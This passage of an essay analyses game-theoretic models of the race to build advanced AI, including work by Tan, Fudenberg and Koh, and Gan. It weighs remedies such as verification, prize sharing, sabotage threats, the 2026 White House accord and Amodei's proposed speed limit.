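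Fear of catastrophe can even speed players up. Suppose a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to work and its rival's only 70%. The player then loses 300 instead of 200 if it lets the rival deploy, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightened everyone, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

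The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player doesn't deploy, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. Tan leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan points out, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so all the harm a war would do counts against striking. Tan thinks AI is different because the loser of the race could not strike back. But a player deciding whether to deploy also needs to know whether its rival would deploy at all.

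Suppose that if one player waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Deploying is then better only if

πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

In the example, q must therefore be above 65%, or above about 83% if the catastrophe is twice as bad. The size of the catastrophe stops mattering only when q is exactly 1, meaning the rival is certain to deploy.

Even then, the rival might not deploy immediately. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research time. If the rival would wait until its AI was 90% likely to work, letting the rival go first would mean a loss of 100, compared with 130 from deploying now.

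Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which each player takes its rival's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed what a first mover could gain. Tan's result is therefore a warning about what happens once rivals stop trying to influence each other, but it does not show that such influence is impossible.

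### Two firms that react to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two rival firms that can influence each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety methods improve at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's AI stays within what those methods can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms face a risk of disaster that tends to rise the further the AI exceeds it, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

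A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Here pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, at the safety limit. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the firms.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, their results are:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can keep doing in equilibrium |
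|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pace |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's capability grows faster by 0.5. A firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falls by 1 for each unit of its rival's, so racing makes each firm's profit grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 is too small to outweigh this gain.

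The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which here is 0.5 × 2 = 1. It comes from the choice facing a firm with a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing to the safe speed lowers the leader's profit growth by 1. The rival's capability grows equally fast either way, so β does not affect the choice. But slowing lets the leader avoid all danger until the rival catches up, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is above 1.

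So in this model, a greater danger makes rivals hold back. Faster progress on safety helps too, because the firms then give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But in the model of three racing labs, better safety methods gave the labs an incentive to go faster.

The firms still hold back less than everyone else would want, because they care only about lost profits and value early profits more than late ones. At a constant hazard of 0.4, they race forever, which makes disaster certain eventually. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted the harm to society would find it easier to pace themselves.

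The result for high hazards also has an exception when AI is already far beyond the safety limit. Pausing then means a long exposure to danger while safety catches up, so the leader may do better to race on even if its rival is willing to pace. Restraint is therefore easiest to establish before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

### Why slowing down alone can fail

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both racing and pacing are stable. By their formulas, pacing together is worth 0.40 times the current rate of profit to each of two evenly matched firms, and racing is worth about 0.345 times that rate. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. This is a trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman believe the race to superintelligence is one too.

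Suppose one firm is at the safety limit, slightly ahead of its rival. If it slows to the safe speed and the rival keeps racing, the rival soon catches up and the race resumes. The leader gets 0.3396 this way, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, so it races.

If the rival started pacing once it had caught up, however, the leader would get about 0.370. By slowing down, the leader risks about 0.005 to gain about 0.025, which is worthwhile if there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in. This assumes that the leader can see at once what the rival does and respond.

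*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is much less encouraging about restraint by one lab. If one of the three labs in Li Gan's model cuts the share of its compute that it uses for research from 50% to 10%, its rivals cut theirs only to 46%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, whereas it would fall to 52% if all three labs made the same cut. If the prize for winning were smaller than Gan assumes, a lab that became slightly more careful could even make its rivals speed up.

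The results differ largely because each lab in Gan's model chooses one speed and keeps to it, so it cannot make staying slow conditional on the others slowing down too. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can set that condition, and the threat of a renewed race can hold them to a pacing arrangement. Both firms pace until either one races, after which both race forever. The threat is credible when racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

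Real companies can react to each other, so each can offer to hold back if the others do, instead of holding back unconditionally. But such an offer, like Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, works only if each company can tell whether the others are holding back.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay before each advance becomes visible to rivals and starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before anyone responds.

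With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula puts the longest delay in a rival's response that pacing can survive at about 0.61 units of time. With that delay, a cheating firm could raise its profits to about 84% above what it would have earned by pacing by the time its rival's response took effect. If the delay were any longer, a firm would gain by cheating even though doing so started a race. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above 1, and cannot survive at all if it is below 0.5.

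Verification shortens the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company. Verification can also reassure a player that overestimates the chance of its rival deploying. In the example from Tan's model, a player that put this chance at 80% would deploy first, but it would wait if inspections lowered its estimate to 50%.

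Tan expects verification to work well early in a race and badly near the end. When inspectors confirm that nobody is close to finishing, each side has time for safety work. But if they report that one side is about to finish, the other may launch an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that public information can make a race between close rivals more dangerous.

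This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the race never ends, and a follower can always catch up with a leader that holds back. Whether verification gets rivals to hold back therefore depends partly on whether one side can win permanently. If one can, inspection has to come with some benefit for the side that is behind.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause like the one Bova and colleagues propose, under which the winner shares its profits, could provide that. Suppose the player that comes second in Tan's model receives a share S of the AI's value. Going first is then better only if V is above

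I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Giving the second player a modest share of the value does little to discourage deployment. In the example, a share of one quarter raises the threshold from 12.5 to only 25. Deploying would benefit the two players together only if V were above 512.5, since each would suffer the full loss from a catastrophe. The second player's share would have to be almost 49% to raise the threshold that far. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player goes first or second, so only the deployment cost of 10 discourages going first, and nearly any extra reward outweighs it.

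The labs in Gan's model respond much more to a smaller prize. If the three labs agreed in advance to split half the prize equally, his formulas imply that the research share would fall from 50% to 8.4% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Splitting the whole prize would lower the risk to 12%. The labs take into account a third of the danger they create, so a smaller prize leaves them with a good reason to slow down.

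A promise to share the gains works only if the winner pays. A court could force a company to honour a windfall clause if the company were still weaker than the government. Rivals know that a state with a decisive advantage would be under no such pressure.

Tan would also make developers deposit money before deploying an AI, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. This penalty falls only on the player that deploys, so it does not cancel. To make that player count the whole expected loss, the potential penalty would have to be twice D, or 2,000 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits could still discourage carelessness that might cause a survivable accident.

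Ordinary liability law has the same limit. If a company expects that no courts would survive a catastrophe, it has little reason to fear being sued for causing one. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this position and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

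### Sharing the research

Labs could also share what they learn. Gan imagines an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes each advance in AI capability. No lab can then get ahead, so speed no longer improves any lab's chance of winning the prize.

Sharing also makes each lab take the whole danger into account. When one lab does more research, all the labs advance together, so the extra research changes the shared danger and the arrival date in the same proportion. Each lab therefore faces the same choice as the industry as a whole. Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the strict common rule.

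Real releases would fall well short of this. A lab that published a few months late would keep a head start, and one that kept its best work secret could still race. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. For Washington, that may be the most serious objection, because American labs would give up their lead over China to stop racing one another.

What the labs share also matters. Publishing safety findings makes every lab's AI less dangerous but does not stop any lab from getting ahead. Reporting how much compute each lab devotes to safety has the same effect.

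### Threatening a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher remedy in 2025. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the United States and China might each keep the other cooperating by threatening to sabotage or destroy its data centres.

Such threats would undermine the assumption behind Tan's cancellation, that a rival is certain to succeed if the other side waits. If a player that waits has a 50% chance of stopping its rival's project, the size of the catastrophe affects the decision again. In the earlier example, that would make waiting the better choice. Neither side would need to trust the other's good intentions. The threat also targets only the side that breaks the agreement, whereas a threat to start racing again endangers both.

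But the threat of sabotage can hold both sides back only if each can find the other's project and damage it badly enough, and each believes that the other would try. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacks on AI projects apply here too. If only one side could carry out such an attack, it could stop its rival and then race on alone. The threat also gives both sides a reason to hide and protect their data centres, which would make verification harder. If the threat failed to deter, the result could be the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

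### Audits without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
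- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

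Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Each lab still gains as much from finishing early. Audits might push labs to do more safety work, but if every lab in his model doubled its safety share of compute to 10%, the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 59%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 67.5%.

This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than a speed limit achieves in the same model. Making the four layers compulsory would not change the conclusion, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

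Gan's model does not cover the quality of the audits or their other possible effects. If auditors confirmed to each company how fast its rivals were advancing, they would shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord does not guarantee this benefit, because it does not require companies to publish audit results.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei has proposed limits on speed as well as audits. In September 2026, Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

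1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

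Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step needs government help, because competition law makes some agreements between rivals difficult.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. In Gan's model, too, delay helps only if the time is used for that work.

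In November, Amodei suggested five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

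Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the rule would delay AI progress if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Both are middle estimates from wide ranges.

In Gan's model, halving every lab's research share causes a delay of about four months and lowers the risk from 75% to 66%. The comparison is rough, because a waiting period would slow research differently, but it suggests that the rule would be worth having even though most of the danger would remain.

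Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice through the period of fastest progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay them by only two or three days.

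In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei wants to slow to about 85 km/h, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

Fourteen days gives very little protection against catastrophe. Lifland sees some value in the practice it gives, and it could also serve as an opening offer to other companies. For the offer to work, those companies would need a way to confirm that Anthropic was keeping its promise, which the embedded evaluators might provide.

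Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over how long a slowdown must last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China raced anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

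### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Some critics suspect the leading companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Amodei's September essay gives this suspicion some support, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

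Rules meant to slow the race could protect the leading labs from competition. If every lab had to cut its research equally, each would keep its place, and the leader would no longer fear being overtaken. Large companies can also afford expensive evaluations more easily. In Gan's model, labs race less when there are fewer of them, so a regulator who cared only about the speed of the race might welcome a drop in the number of competitors.

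However, the effect depends on what the rule limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader at the safety limit slows down while its rival catches up, so the leader makes the sacrifice. A waiting period could work similarly if it applied only to models more capable than any before them, because companies behind the frontier could keep using models at existing capability levels to improve their own.

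Competition law could also treat an agreement on safety differently from an agreement on prices. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting by its effects instead of banning it outright. A pacing rule could therefore be allowed, but it could still harm customers, who might get more computing power from existing models while waiting longer for better ones.

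The companies' interest in a slowdown is a good reason to have someone else write the rule, but we can infer little from it about whether the danger is real or whether companies could slow down without a rule. Amodei's proposal at least leaves room for stricter regulation. According to Mowshowitz, he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

### Washington and Beijing

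A rule that binds every American company still leaves China free to race. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Under Amodei's plan, Washington would negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips.

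These two aims may conflict. Chip controls could make a slowdown safer for the United States by protecting its lead, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind. China's commerce ministry has already attacked the plan.

Talks between the two governments are at an early stage. During a state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

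Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries. If so, a hotline would help but would not remove the main obstacle, which is that neither government can see how fast the other is developing AI. Without that information, neither can tell whether the other is also holding back. The hotline could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it would give officials some practice in sharing bad news.
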